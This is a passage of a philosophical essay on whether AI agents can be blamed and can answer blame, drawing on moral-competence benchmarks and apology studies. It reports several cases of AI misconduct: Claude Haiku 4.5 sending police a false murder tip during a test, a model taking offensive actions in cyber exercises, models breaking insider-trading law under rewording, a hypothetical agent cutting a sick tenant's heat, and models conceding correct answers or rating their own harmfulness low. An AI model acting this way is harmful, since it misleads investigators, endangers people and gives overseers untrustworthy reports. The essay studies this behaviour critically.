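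Talbert similarly concedes that resentment may, strictly speaking, include the thought that the wrongdoer could have understood the moral reasons against what he did. If so, resentment does not fit a psychopath. But Talbert thinks a closely related emotion would fit, and would feel very much like blaming someone. This concession makes his view more plausible but brings it closer to Mason's, since she already allows anger at JoJo as a form of detached blame.

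His strongest point against Nelkin is that an unused ability to see that an act is wrong does not explain blameworthy indifference. Nelkin says this kind of indifference involves being aware of something and still not caring. But a person who could have seen that an act was wrong, but did not, was not aware that it was wrong. If real disrespect requires awareness, only people who knowingly do wrong are capable of it, and we again have to excuse most wrongdoers.

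This is also a problem for Mason's later view, although she is not Talbert's target. Her 2024 test does not require that Aunt Bertha knew better, only that she could have worked it out. Bertha's remark that two men should not raise children may therefore express the same attitude as it would from a true outsider. If ordinary blame responded only to that attitude, it would fit both of them or neither. Mason needs another reason to separate them, and the obvious one is that Bertha can answer us.

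Talbert also needs a threshold for who can be blamed. He does not think we can blame a wild animal for injuring George, because evaluative judgements do not inform an animal's behaviour richly enough, but he does not say how richly they must inform it. Neither he nor Watson discusses machines in these papers. The heating agent would be hard to classify, since it predicts harm as accurately as Potter does but may have as few aims as Psychlops.

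### Understanding a demand

The main argument for restricting ordinary blame is based on the idea that blame makes a demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson argued in 1987 that attitudes such as resentment are "incipiently forms of communication". They communicate a moral demand, so expressing them makes sense only if the other person can understand it. R. Jay Wallace similarly argues that it is reasonable to hold someone accountable only if he is at least a candidate for exchanging moral criticism and justification. Stephen Darwall also defends a conversational view of responsibility. McKenna adds that a person whose moral understanding is badly enough impaired cannot begin the conversation, because his actions lack the kind of moral quality that blame responds to.

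The argument depends on what "understand" means. JoJo makes demands himself, so he knows what they are. He would understand his prisoner's words and know that she was accusing him of something, but he could not see why this gave him any reason to have acted differently. He can be the target of her demand if understanding it only means knowing what it says, but not if he must also see that it has some authority. An argument that relies on this stricter sense needs support from something other than the nature of demands, because people often make demands of opponents who reject their authority, as strikers do when an employer refuses to recognise their union.

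In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same name, Angela Smith (2012) holds that to blame someone is, at least implicitly, to demand that she justify herself. It makes no sense to demand this about a person's height, but it does about anything that reflects her judgement of what she has reason to do. Smith doesn't discuss JoJo, but he could meet this demand by telling his prisoner that her pain mattered less than keeping order. That is an appalling justification, but it is the kind of answer demanded. So ordinary blame could be a demand and still fit an outsider.

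Shoemaker thinks we should distinguish being answerable in this way from being accountable, which means being open to sanctions, including angry reproach, for flouting the demands that define a relationship. In one of his examples, a man keeps giving his wife carnations on their anniversary despite her repeated hints that she wants something else, and eventually she gives up in disappointment. In another, she discovers he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker takes these reactions to reflect two kinds of responsibility. Smith thinks there is only one kind, and that the affairs are just much worse. In her version of the first story, the wife finally loses her temper about the carnations. The husband has done nothing new, so it would be odd if he had become responsible in a new way. Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, likewise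 doubts that Shoemaker's reasons for requiring certain abilities for each kind of responsibility are strong enough to support the distinction.

Mason can accept that we may ask an outsider to justify himself, but say that we ask for more when we blame someone in the ordinary way. If the husband explained calmly that he did not think fidelity was important, his wife would have her answer but be no less angry, because she wants him to see that he wronged her. Coleen Macnamara doubts that blame is a demand, but still thinks that when we blame a wrongdoer we call on him to recognise the moral significance of what he did. JoJo, as he is, cannot recognise that significance.

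Some philosophers, including Wallace, instead defend the restriction by appealing to fairness. Blame is unpleasant to receive, and it seems unfair to inflict it on people whom we could not reasonably expect to do better. Mason cannot easily use this argument, because contempt and exclusion are unpleasant too, and she thinks both can fit JoJo.

### Treating outsiders as members

Parents often blame small children before the children can understand why. A father asks his three-year-old how she could hit her brother, as though she already knew it was wrong. She comes to know it partly because people keep talking to her this way. This kind of blame is proleptic, meaning that the person blaming treats something as already true in order to help make it true.

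According to Flanders's review of *Ways to be Blameworthy*, Mason thinks we sometimes blame people who do not yet belong to the moral community in order to draw them into it. Flanders places this proleptic blame between ordinary and detached blame. He thinks we may also direct it at people who are drifting away from the morality we share with them.

In proleptic blame, we talk to an outsider as if he were a member. This can be sensible, but it does not make him blameworthy, which would require the blame to fit him as he is now. The father may be doing what a good parent should, but his daughter is not yet to blame for hitting her brother. Mason can therefore recommend proleptic blame and keep her restriction on ordinary blame.

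Bagley gives it a larger role in *Properly Proleptic Blame*. He begins with a puzzle about blame that demands recognition. If the wrongdoer would come to appreciate the demand by reasoning soundly from his existing motivations, then he has made a mistake in deliberation, and hostility seems unnecessary. But if sound reasoning would not lead him to appreciate it, addressing him is futile. Bagley's solution is that a person's reasons can be indeterminate, and that blame is a proleptic response to this indeterminacy.

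Mason can answer the first half of the puzzle, because she thinks people like Aunt Bertha have failed to try hard enough, which is worse than a slip in reasoning. Bagley's solution is more useful for Mason's borderline cases. For example, there may be no fact about whether Huckleberry Finn's outlook as a whole supports his concern for Jim or his belief that helping Jim is wrong. Someone who blamed Huck for thinking of turning Jim in would be pressing him to let his concern for Jim win. This could be more than a useful pretence, since nothing in Huck's outlook rules it out. Bagley's solution is much less help with JoJo, whose outlook seems to give him no reason to spare his prisoners.

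To show that ordinary blame doesn't apply to JoJo, Mason has to defend the premise that such blame seeks an acknowledgement the wrongdoer could give from values he already holds or could reach by trying. Saying that we would like an acknowledgement is not enough, since JoJo's prisoner might like one too. Mason has to explain why the prisoner's outcry is a different kind of blame from that of a woman whose torturer knew better, although both women may feel the same and use the same words.

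Talbert, and anyone else who thinks lack of concern is enough for blame, must defend the premise that an act can express blameworthy disregard for a person even if the agent could never have understood that she had a claim on him. They must also explain why this is true of JoJo and not of Psychlops. Björnsson and Bykvist don't need that premise, because they still require the wrongdoer to be able to recognise what he did. But they must show that it can be fitting to blame him for missing something he could see only once someone had blamed him.

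## Do AI systems grasp morality?

JoJo is an outsider because nothing he accepts would lead him to see that his prisoners have a claim on him. On Mason's account, a strange origin is only evidence about what someone understands. The fact that AI systems had no childhood among us is weak evidence that they are even further outside, because a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and most AI agents, begins by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. That writing includes sermons, court judgments, advice columns and tenants' complaints about their landlords. JoJo and Bill, the sincere sexist from the isolated community, grew up without most of this. Mason writes only about human beings, so asking whether a model could have a good enough grasp of Morality extends her view. But if a model lacks that grasp, the reason can't be that it never encountered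 our Morality.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, argues that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding just from learning to predict text. He finds this puzzling because the same text contains plenty of terrible moral reasoning. Part of the explanation may be that developers then train the model further on their own standards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its standards in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The company writes there that the people who create AI systems have a chance to help them "embody the best in humanity", and that it hopes the document is a step in that direction. So it wants Claude to take its standards from the best of human culture rather than from a separate morality for machines.

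That is a developer's hope, which is poor evidence of what its product is like. Contact with our morality is also not enough, since a model might know our standards without accepting that they apply to it. But it could hardly accept standards it did not know, so the first question is what models can do.

### Noticing and weighing

The heating agent predicted the harm to the tenant but gave it no weight. It lacked what researchers call moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally important facts when nobody has pointed to them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested six models for this ability in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked the models and some members of the public to analyze short descriptions of moral problems. Nearly 600 other people then chose the better of two answers without knowing who or what had written them.

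On twelve cases from earlier research, four of the six models beat the public at identifying what mattered morally, and none did worse. The researchers then wrote twelve new cases, removed the morally loaded words and hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. On these, three models did worse than the public. The worst was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score implies that judges would prefer its answer to a human one about 41 times in 100. The deficit is real but not huge, and the comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each case. Developers have since replaced all six models.

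Lazar, who worked on that study, has since changed his mind about what it showed. His lab built 1,000 cases and had newer models list the moral considerations in two versions of each, one clean and one with added noise, such as irrelevant detail or a surrounding chat. The lists largely matched. Lazar says the models "see right through the noise", although he allows that the test may be too easy. He also points out that anyone who summarizes a real situation in 500 words has already picked out most of what is morally relevant.

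Moral reasoning requires weighing considerations as well as noticing them. *MoReBench* (2025) tests models on both. For the test, 53 experts, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 for each. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a particular person's interests or to explain why one consideration outweighs another. Another model checked the written reasoning of fourteen models against these criteria. On average, the reasoning met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 52.7% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 47.9% of those about weighing them. One model, for example, left out the patients when reasoning about a dilemma on using AI for mental health care.

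Lazar objects to concluding that the models missed about half of what mattered. Nobody knows how well a person would have scored, he argues, because the experts were writing criteria while the models were writing analyses. When he and a colleague gave models the experts' task, the score rose to as much as 89%. He concludes that reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

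His result shows that models can produce most of the relevant considerations when someone asks for a complete list. But nobody asked the heating agent for a list; it was trying to cut a bill, and the tenant's health was one entry among many in its files. Similarly, a manager who would give an excellent talk on fairness at work may still schedule every late shift for the one employee who never complains. On Mason's 2024 test, failing to notice in the moment what she could work out does not excuse her, because the test depends on what she could have reached with more effort. High scores on written cases are therefore quite good evidence that a model could pass the test, but poor evidence about how it will act.

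### The same case in different words

A person who grasps Morality should also give roughly the same verdict on a case when its wording changes. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models as agents in three invented jobs. In one, the agent monitors an industrial plant and detects a leak, but its instructions are to wait for a legal review. In another, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already said she can't afford one. They wrote each situation in five ways that kept every morally relevant fact and every number the same. They also raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each combination 100 times.

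Rewording alone could reverse what a model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of choosing a given action differed by as much as 99 percentage points between two wordings of the same case, and the largest gap was above 50 points for eight of the nine models. But models also responded to things that matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it was up to half the customer's monthly pension.

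The researchers designed these dilemmas so that both options were defensible, and a small change may sway someone who is torn between them. So the 99-point gap is weaker evidence against a grasp of Morality than it seems. But this defence doesn't apply to an earlier scenario about insider trading, which is illegal and not a close call. There, rewording changed the rate at which a model broke the law by up to 88.7 points. The defence also doesn't apply to cases in which the researchers removed the conflict. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was so committed to openness that it insisted on telling a customer details of a data policy, even though the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead.

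Lazar's lab found a similar unevenness in models' values. The lab had models choose between statements and wrote seven versions of each statement, from the least to the most worth choosing. A series might run from curing one patient to curing a thousand. As a statement gets better, a model with coherent values should choose it more often over the same alternative. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, and a model that had been through only the first stage of training scored 10%. Lazar suspects that the coherence comes from the later training and fades on topics far from it, but he has not yet tested this.

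Another of the lab's studies counts more strongly against the view that models understand why rules matter. The researchers asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them, when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests almost as often as they refused objectionable ones. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished the two kinds of request better, though not perfectly. Lazar blames the way companies train models to comply with rules, and doubts that the models are unable to tell the difference. Still, the result looks like what one would expect from someone who had learned what is forbidden without ever asking why.

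This looks more like a patchy grasp of Morality than no grasp at all. Bill and JoJo were wrong in the same way every time, whereas these models often get the answer right and then get it wrong when someone rearranges the sentence. None of the people in Mason's examples is quite like that. The closest is a person with isolated gaps in her understanding, but her gaps stay the same, and we can identify them.

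Libert and colleagues offer two explanations, and their data fit both. The model may have a settled way of deciding that the wording interferes with, or it may have no settled way of deciding and simply respond to surface wording. If the second explanation is right, a model that condemns cruelty in one conversation has not shown that it opposes cruelty.

### Imitation without understanding

A more radical objection is that even a perfectly steady model would only be imitating us. Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility belongs only to agents who can commit themselves to things. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat has a thought that means something to her, and she can later recognise whether she kept the promise. A thermometer that reads 22°C has no such thoughts. Its reading is about the temperature only because we use it that way,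 and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks that language models are like the thermometer. At each step, a model calculates the probability of each possible next word, and a sampling procedure picks one. The pick can vary between runs, but random variation is not a choice. He says the argument also applies to models that write out their reasoning before answering, because they produce the reasoning in the same way.

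Keshet's description of training is incomplete. He says that training involves no sampling and aims only at statistical patterns in language. Developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and a scoring process rewards the better ones. This doesn't refute him, since rewards could simply produce a better mimic. A more serious problem is that he infers what a model has learned from what its training rewarded. A student may study law only to pass exams and come to understand it anyway, because understanding is the best way to pass. Similarly, the best way to predict how a judge's ruling will continue may be to keep track of the issues that decide the case.

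Keshet anticipates an objection from functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. He replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about how internal states affect one another, so this reply works mainly against a cruder view on which only behaviour matters. He adds that even the right organisation would not be enough unless the states had meaning for the system. Functionalists deny this, and no score on a moral test could settle the disagreement.

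One of Keshet's arguments is easier to check. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later write a justification for breaking them, and Keshet says that it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding. The studies of wording and coherence give him some support, but they also show that coherence is a matter of degree. A model that scores 75% for coherence is more consistent than a random generator of opinions but less consistent than a person with settled principles. People are not fully coherent either, though they usually feel some pressure to explain themselves when a friend points out an inconsistency.

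*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if we reserve moral competence for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. This is probably right, but it cannot settle whether they are open to blame, because the definition already includes responsibility. Mason's account may also not require concern for others, since she thinks ordinary blame fits even the unmoved Scrooge. If a model really did recognise wrongs but had no feelings about them, it would be in a similar position.

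That condition remains unproved. Keshet has not shown that models understand nothing, and the test scores do not show that they understand what they write. But he does make clear that a correct moral verdict could come from either a standard the model holds or a text it can reproduce. The more often the verdict holds up under rewording, in unfamiliar cases and under pressure to give it up, the less natural the second explanation becomes.

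### Asking a model to review its own conduct

To apply Mason's 2024 test to human beings, we usually have to guess what they could have worked out. Nobody can send the 1952 father back to the week when he opened his sons' savings account and ask him to think about it for another hour. With a model, we can do something close to this. Mason doesn't propose it, but her test suggests a procedure:

1. Save the record of what the agent did, with everything it had available at the time and nothing that came out later.
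2. Start a new session with the same version of the model, show it the record and ask for its opinion of the conduct. The question should not hint that anything went wrong, and should not reveal that the agent was the same model, since that might prompt it to defend itself or to confess out of habit.
3. Repeat this many times, using several wordings of the question and the record.
4. Do the same with a similar record of harmless conduct, to catch a model that finds fault with everything.
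5. Count how often the model condemns the act, and check whether its reasons concern the harm and match what it says about other cases.

"Condemns" here means only that the model produces a verdict that the act was wrong.

Suppose two landlords use different AI models to run their heating, and each agent turns off the heat after predicting that an elderly tenant will probably end up in hospital. Each model then reviews a record of the act 100 times (the numbers here are invented). Model A condemns it in 95 reviews, usually because the danger to the tenant should have outweighed the saving. Model B condemns it in 5 and praises the agent for meeting its target in the rest. When the record instead shows an agent turning down the heat in an empty flat, each model objects in 3 of 100 reviews.

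Model A is more like Aunt Bertha. It apparently had access to the standard it needed but did not apply it to what it was doing. If we can speak of a model's own standards, it acted wrongly by them. Model B is more like JoJo, at least about this kind of case, because going over the facts again does not lead it to a better answer. So if a lack of moral understanding were the only obstacle to ordinary blame, the tenant's daughter would have a stronger case against Model A than against Model B.

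Wording could account for more of the difference than chance, which could account for only a few points. Model A's 95 might consist of 80 out of 80 across four wordings and 15 out of 20 on the fifth, and the model might score even lower on a sixth. This is why step 3 is so important. Libert and colleagues would have been misled about several models if they had tested each on a single wording.

Even a steady 95 would not show that Model A knew, at any level, that it was doing wrong when it turned off the heat. Mason required such knowledge in 2015, so the result cannot show that ordinary blame fits the model by her earlier standard. It may not even show that the model could have recognized the wrong without help. Asking for the model's opinion directs its attention to the conduct, which an instruction to cut costs does not do, and a person who sees her mistake only when someone asks about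 it has had some help. The help is slight, since the question supplies no moral idea that the model lacked. It is closer to the pointed question from Bertha's niece than to the long education that JoJo would need.

It is also unclear whether the reviewer and the agent are the same individual. They run on the same trained network, but Libert and colleagues warn that one network can behave like agents of differing moral competence depending on its instructions, its tools and how much randomness its operator allows. In their insider trading tests, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at the least random setting and in 53.3% at a more random one. Lazar wonders whether, when single answers vary, the model's true answer is the one that a large sample clearly converges on. If so, we can learn a good deal about what Model A thinks from the 95 of 100 result, but the agent that turned off the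 heat was a single run. We would be blaming that run for failing to reach a conclusion that may belong only to the sample as a whole.

Model B's low score could also have an innocent explanation. The model may have treated the record as fiction, or its developer may have trained it not to criticise a customer's instructions. Evaluators should ask it directly whether risking a tenant's health to save money is wrong. If it says yes in general but still approves of the record, it has the principle but cannot apply it, which is a different failing from JoJo's. A high score can also mislead. A developer could raise Model B's score to 95 by training it to write disapproving reviews, but the model might still make decisions that leave tenants just as cold.

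### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed this in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the main facts from the company's account. Haiku's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages was about the killing and had a form for tips. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Haiku wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" around a street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer.

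The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among the behaviours it found, and says that the cases had minimal real-world impact. The police took the matter more seriously, saying in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". Nobody had mentioned the family to Haiku, but a person who found the form would not have needed to be told about them.

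Whether Haiku resembles any of Mason's wrongdoers depends on what lay behind the tip:

1. It did not know that the site was real. It would then have been ignorant of a fact, like the woman who pulls a lever without knowing that it works a puppy-killing device.
2. It knew that the site was real and saw nothing wrong with making up a tip. This would be moral ignorance, and Mason's 2024 test would apply.
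3. It knew better and did it anyway. If so, its act would come closest to the wrongs for which Rosen and Zimmerman allow blame.

The request for "example tasks" is some evidence that Haiku didn't know the site was real. It could suggest an exercise in which the content doesn't matter, and the tip reads like sample text typed in to test a form. The tip also mentions a description that did not exist, which fits this reading, since a liar who wanted the police to believe him would probably have checked the page. But a ban on purchases and destructive submissions would be rather pointless if the pages were only mock-ups, so Haiku had reason to suspect that what it sent would reach a real recipient.

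The same facts fit moral ignorance about as well. Haiku may have treated the page and its form like any others, and never connected what it wrote with detectives who might act on it. It may not have considered whether the site was real. In a person, that would be hard to distinguish from not caring, because most people would want to know whether a police form about a murder was real before inventing a witness.

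Nothing in the task, the instructions or the wording of the tip suggests that Haiku knew better. To support the claim that it did, we would need some sign, most naturally in its reasoning during the run, that it had noticed the deception or the possible harm and carried on anyway. The instructions did give it a premise from which it could have worked out the answer, because submitting a false lead in a murder inquiry is destructive. This supports the weaker claim that it should have known better, at least by the rules it had been given.

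The evidence therefore supports either of the first two readings, but an experiment could show which is correct. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of more serious incidents, in which Claude models had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. The company edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm. A belief that nothing was real therefore cannot be the whole explanation in that case.

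It would be easy to make the same edit to the Philadelphia run. If Haiku stopped inventing tips once the page made clear that detectives would read them, its mistake was probably about the facts. If it continued, ignorance of the facts would no longer excuse it, and the review procedure could show whether it condemns such tips when it sees them in a record. If it often condemned them, it would be like Model A, an agent that could have worked out what was wrong from standards it can already apply. If it still saw nothing wrong, it would be closer to Model B, and Mason's case for ordinary blame would be weaker.

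## Can an AI system answer blame?

Suppose the tenant's daughter sends the heating agent a furious message, and it replies that it is deeply sorry and that her mother's health should have come first. If a human caretaker had written this, the daughter would have much of what an ordinary blamer wants. On Mason's account, the blamer demands that the wrongdoer recognise the wrong and perhaps feel remorse. The 2015 paper adds amends, which usually means behaving differently and staying in contact long enough for the change to count. Mason applies none of this to machines, so asking whether the agent can meet these demands extends her view.

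Blame can fit people who refuse to answer it. Solomon, the professor who ignores his female colleagues' work, owes them an admission even while he denies everything. But Solomon is able to give one, and Mason exempts JoJo because JoJo is not. A system that grasped Morality well enough, as Solomon does, but could not answer blame at all, like JoJo, would be hard to classify.

### Admitting fault

People sometimes apologise just to end an argument. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, looked for something similar in fourteen language models. They asked 210 questions in fields such as health, law and history, then objected to every answer, right or wrong, with stock complaints ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". One of the fourteen, Llama 3.3 70B, also classified all 32,340 replies, and a human expert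 checked a sample of 320.

About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, compared with 68% of replies without an apology. An apology was therefore only slight evidence that a model had changed its position. Apologies became more common as the complaints grew harsher, rising from 22.5% to 42.4%, although the harsh complaints contained no more evidence than the mild ones. On factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were correct, so the models were presumably apologising mostly for correct answers.

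Some of this apologizing is courtesy, as when a shop assistant says sorry about the queue without confessing to anything. But the daughter wants a confession, and she can't tell from the agent's wording whether she has one.

One of the stock complaints, "That advice could cause real harm," comes close to blame. When users said this, GPT-5.2 kept its original claim 24.5 percentage points less often than it usually did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 19.9 points more often. The complaint did not identify any harm, so neither model can have been responding to one. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, yielded to the user 26 points more often than the average model, so a detective who accused it would have learned very little from a confession.

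A better sign of recognition is that a model, when challenged, changes its answer more readily if it is wrong than if it is right. Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured this in four small models. Each one answered multiple-choice questions, and Lee then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to right and wrong answers alike. When a model called Qwen3-4B was limited to about 70 words, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With a limit about ten times as long, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. If half its original answers had been right, the short replies would have made about three corrections for every two right answers abandoned, which is not much better than changing answers at random. The long replies would have done much better than random, with about three corrections for every right answer abandoned.

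Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B more resistant to pressure by adjusting its internal activity. In a test where the model had to answer without reasoning first, the strongest adjustment completely stopped it from abandoning right answers, but its rate of correcting wrong ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. This doesn't help anyone who wants the model to admit fault, because admitting a mistake requires giving up the wrong answer.

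Another of the models, OLMo-2 7B, began 80% of its replies with something like "You're right", although 59% of its first answers had been correct. So in at least 39% of its replies, it conceded a mistake it had not made.

*Room to Reconsider* is more encouraging than *Not One Belief* (2026), which found that empty challenges made models drop correct answers to short factual questions but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. The results may differ because thinking for longer helps a model with a question it can work out, but not with a name or date it never learned. Moral faults should be more like questions that can be worked out, at least for wrongdoers who meet Mason's 2024 test, because they already accept the principles from which the right answer follows.

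Models also tend to overlook errors in their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors that models could catch in text from elsewhere but not in their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error often prompted a correction. This seems similar to Mason's idea that blame reminds people of what they already know, but "Wait" does not blame anyone. A model that corrects itself after a rebuke may therefore be responding to the interruption rather than the blame.

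A detailed confession is not much better evidence than a brief one. Brianne Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three exam answers to students aged 17, 28 and 45. She then told the models the correct matches and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-4o were almost equally inaccurate, at 23% and 25% correct, when guessing would have scored 33%. But DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, and GPT-4o did so in only 2 of 114. In this small study, how fully a model confessed depended more on its style than on how much it had got wrong.

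All of these experiments concern errors of fact. A moral version could use Models A and B, the two heating agents from the review procedure. An accuser would confront each model with equal anger about the tenant who went to hospital and about the flat that was empty when the heat went down, without mentioning the danger to the tenant. If Model A admitted fault in the first case, named the danger unprompted, and politely denied fault in the second, that would be good evidence of recognition. If it apologised for both, the daughter could not tell from its apology whether it recognised what it had done wrong.

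### What an apology takes

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz 2025) argues that even a well-aimed apology from a chatbot is a rote one, like the recording that apologises to callers on hold. The paper contrasts this with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, in which the person apologising accepts responsibility, names the harm and the principle that made it wrong, regrets it without reservation and commits to reform. Smith lists twelve such features, and many genuine human apologies lack some of them, so a chatbot's failure to meet his ideal doesn't show that it cannot apologise at all. The paper gives further arguments that chatbots cannot apologise.

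One argument concerns language. Apologising is an act, like an umpire's calling a player out, and we need attitudes about ourselves to do it. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of people writing "I". Yet a woman who hears a man say "I am angry" does not conclude that she is angry. This shows that repeating first-person sentences is not enough for first-person belief, but not that a chatbot can only repeat them. If the heating agent could reliably pick out its own actions from a log that also recorded another agent's, and accepted fault only for its own, it would have at least part of what Magnus and colleagues say is missing.

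Magnus and colleagues' other argument is about moral agency. They hold that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, cannot make plans or cultivate long relationships, and apologise whenever someone complains, with or without good reason. Alnasser and colleagues provide plenty of support for the last point, but chatbots can be more or less indiscriminate in apologising, and Qwen3-4B became more discriminating when given only more room to think. Magnus and colleagues accept that future chatbots might refuse to apologise when they have done nothing wrong, and might match their expressions of regret to the seriousness of the harm, but think that such systems would still not experience remorse or take responsibility.

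Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot has apologised teaches us nothing about the world, only about an imaginary speaker. By contrast, when a chatbot gives the time of high tide, we can treat the sentence as an assertion and learn about the tide, even if the chatbot cannot really assert anything. They allow an exception for a chatbot that apologised only when it had made a mistake, since its apologies would show us where the mistakes were. That would be valuable, but a warning light on a boiler could do the same job without anyone feeling that it had answered them.

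### Remorse and consciousness

Remorse hurts, so a system that feels nothing cannot have it in the ordinary sense. Some philosophers go further and say that moral agency requires consciousness. Véliz, for example, calls algorithms "moral zombies". Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature. She accepts that a moral agent's information has to be available for memory and reasoning, but denies that this has to feel like anything.

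Semler argues that four capacities required for moral agency are each possible without consciousness: acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. Intentional action, for instance, requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn believes Switzerland is a country and relies on this when she packs her passport for Zurich, but the belief has no particular feel. Thea can want a marker for the whiteboard without any sensation of wanting.

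A critic could reply that Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, and that their unfelt beliefs and desires may depend on feelings they have at other times. Semler's better argument is that the leading theories define belief by what it represents, how it shows in behaviour, or its causes and effects, and none of them mentions feeling. The critic then has to explain what feeling adds.

She does not claim that existing AI systems qualify. She suggests that having a concept may require using it flexibly, so that someone who can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" can also think "dogs are scary" and "cats are cute." Having moral concepts requires at least being able to tell moral rules from conventions. Models whose verdicts change when someone rewords the case may well fail a demanding version of this test.

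Even if Semler is right that an unfeeling system could do wrong and recognise it, it doesn't follow that the system could be sorry. The system can't answer ordinary blame on the stronger version of Mason's demand, which requires remorse. On the weaker version, which requires only recognition, it can answer as well as Scrooge can, but the blamer still hopes for remorse. Scrooge's clerk can hope that his employer will one day feel it, whereas it makes no sense to hope for remorse from something we know can't feel it.

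Perhaps remorse does not have to be felt. *Can machines have emotions?* (Vaidya 2024) rejects the common argument that machines cannot have emotions because they cannot feel. Remorse includes a judgement that one has done wrong, thoughts that keep returning to it, and a willingness to give something up to put it right. A system could have all of these without any pain, and they might be enough if we want remorse mainly because remorseful people are less likely to repeat the wrong. They would not be enough for someone who wants the wrong to weigh on the wrongdoer as it weighs on her. Asking the system whether it feels guilt would not settle the question, because models learned to write about guilt from people who felt it.

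### What a rebuke can change

A rebuke can change an AI agent's conduct in three ways, which differ in how long the change lasts and who makes it.

The underlying network doesn't change during a conversation. The daughter's message becomes part of the text the model processes, which may be enough to make the agent keep the heat on for the rest of the session. Of the three changes, this one responds most directly to what she wrote. But the next session begins without her message unless the software carries it over. Magnus and colleagues point out that free versions of chatbots may not do this and that users may turn it off for privacy. A caretaker who was considerate during a phone call but forgot the complaint when it ended would not have reformed.

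Stored memory lasts longer. After the complaint, the agent might save a note to check the medical files before it lowers the heat, much as a forgetful parent sets an alarm, and the software would insert the note into later sessions. If the landlord wrote the same note, the agent might behave exactly the same, but it would be following an instruction. The difference matters because the blamer asks the wrongdoer to change, and a wrongdoer who changes only under new orders has not done so in the way the blamer asked. Even the agent's own note might be only a rule about radiators. The agent would give better evidence that it had learned a lesson if it also kept the air conditioning on in a heatwave for a tenant with a weak heart.

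Retraining alters the network itself, so the effect can last and reach every copy made afterwards. But the developer decides what to reward, and the agent that receives the complaint may have no part in the decision. If doctors gave JoJo a drug that made him kind, his prisoners would be safer, but he would not have answered any of them. In one intermediate case, a developer could collect a model's verdicts on its own past conduct and train the next version on them, so that the model's recognition of a wrong would help bring about the change. This is still different from a man who asks for treatment because he is ashamed of his temper. He has done something about it himself, even though a therapist does much of the work, whereas the model did not ask to be retrained.

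An apology usually includes a promise not to repeat the offence. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, give reasons to discount that promise when it comes from a model. They had models predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, one of which measured how often a model drops a correct answer when a user objects. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04, where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But the models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28, so they showed no special knowledge of themselves. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

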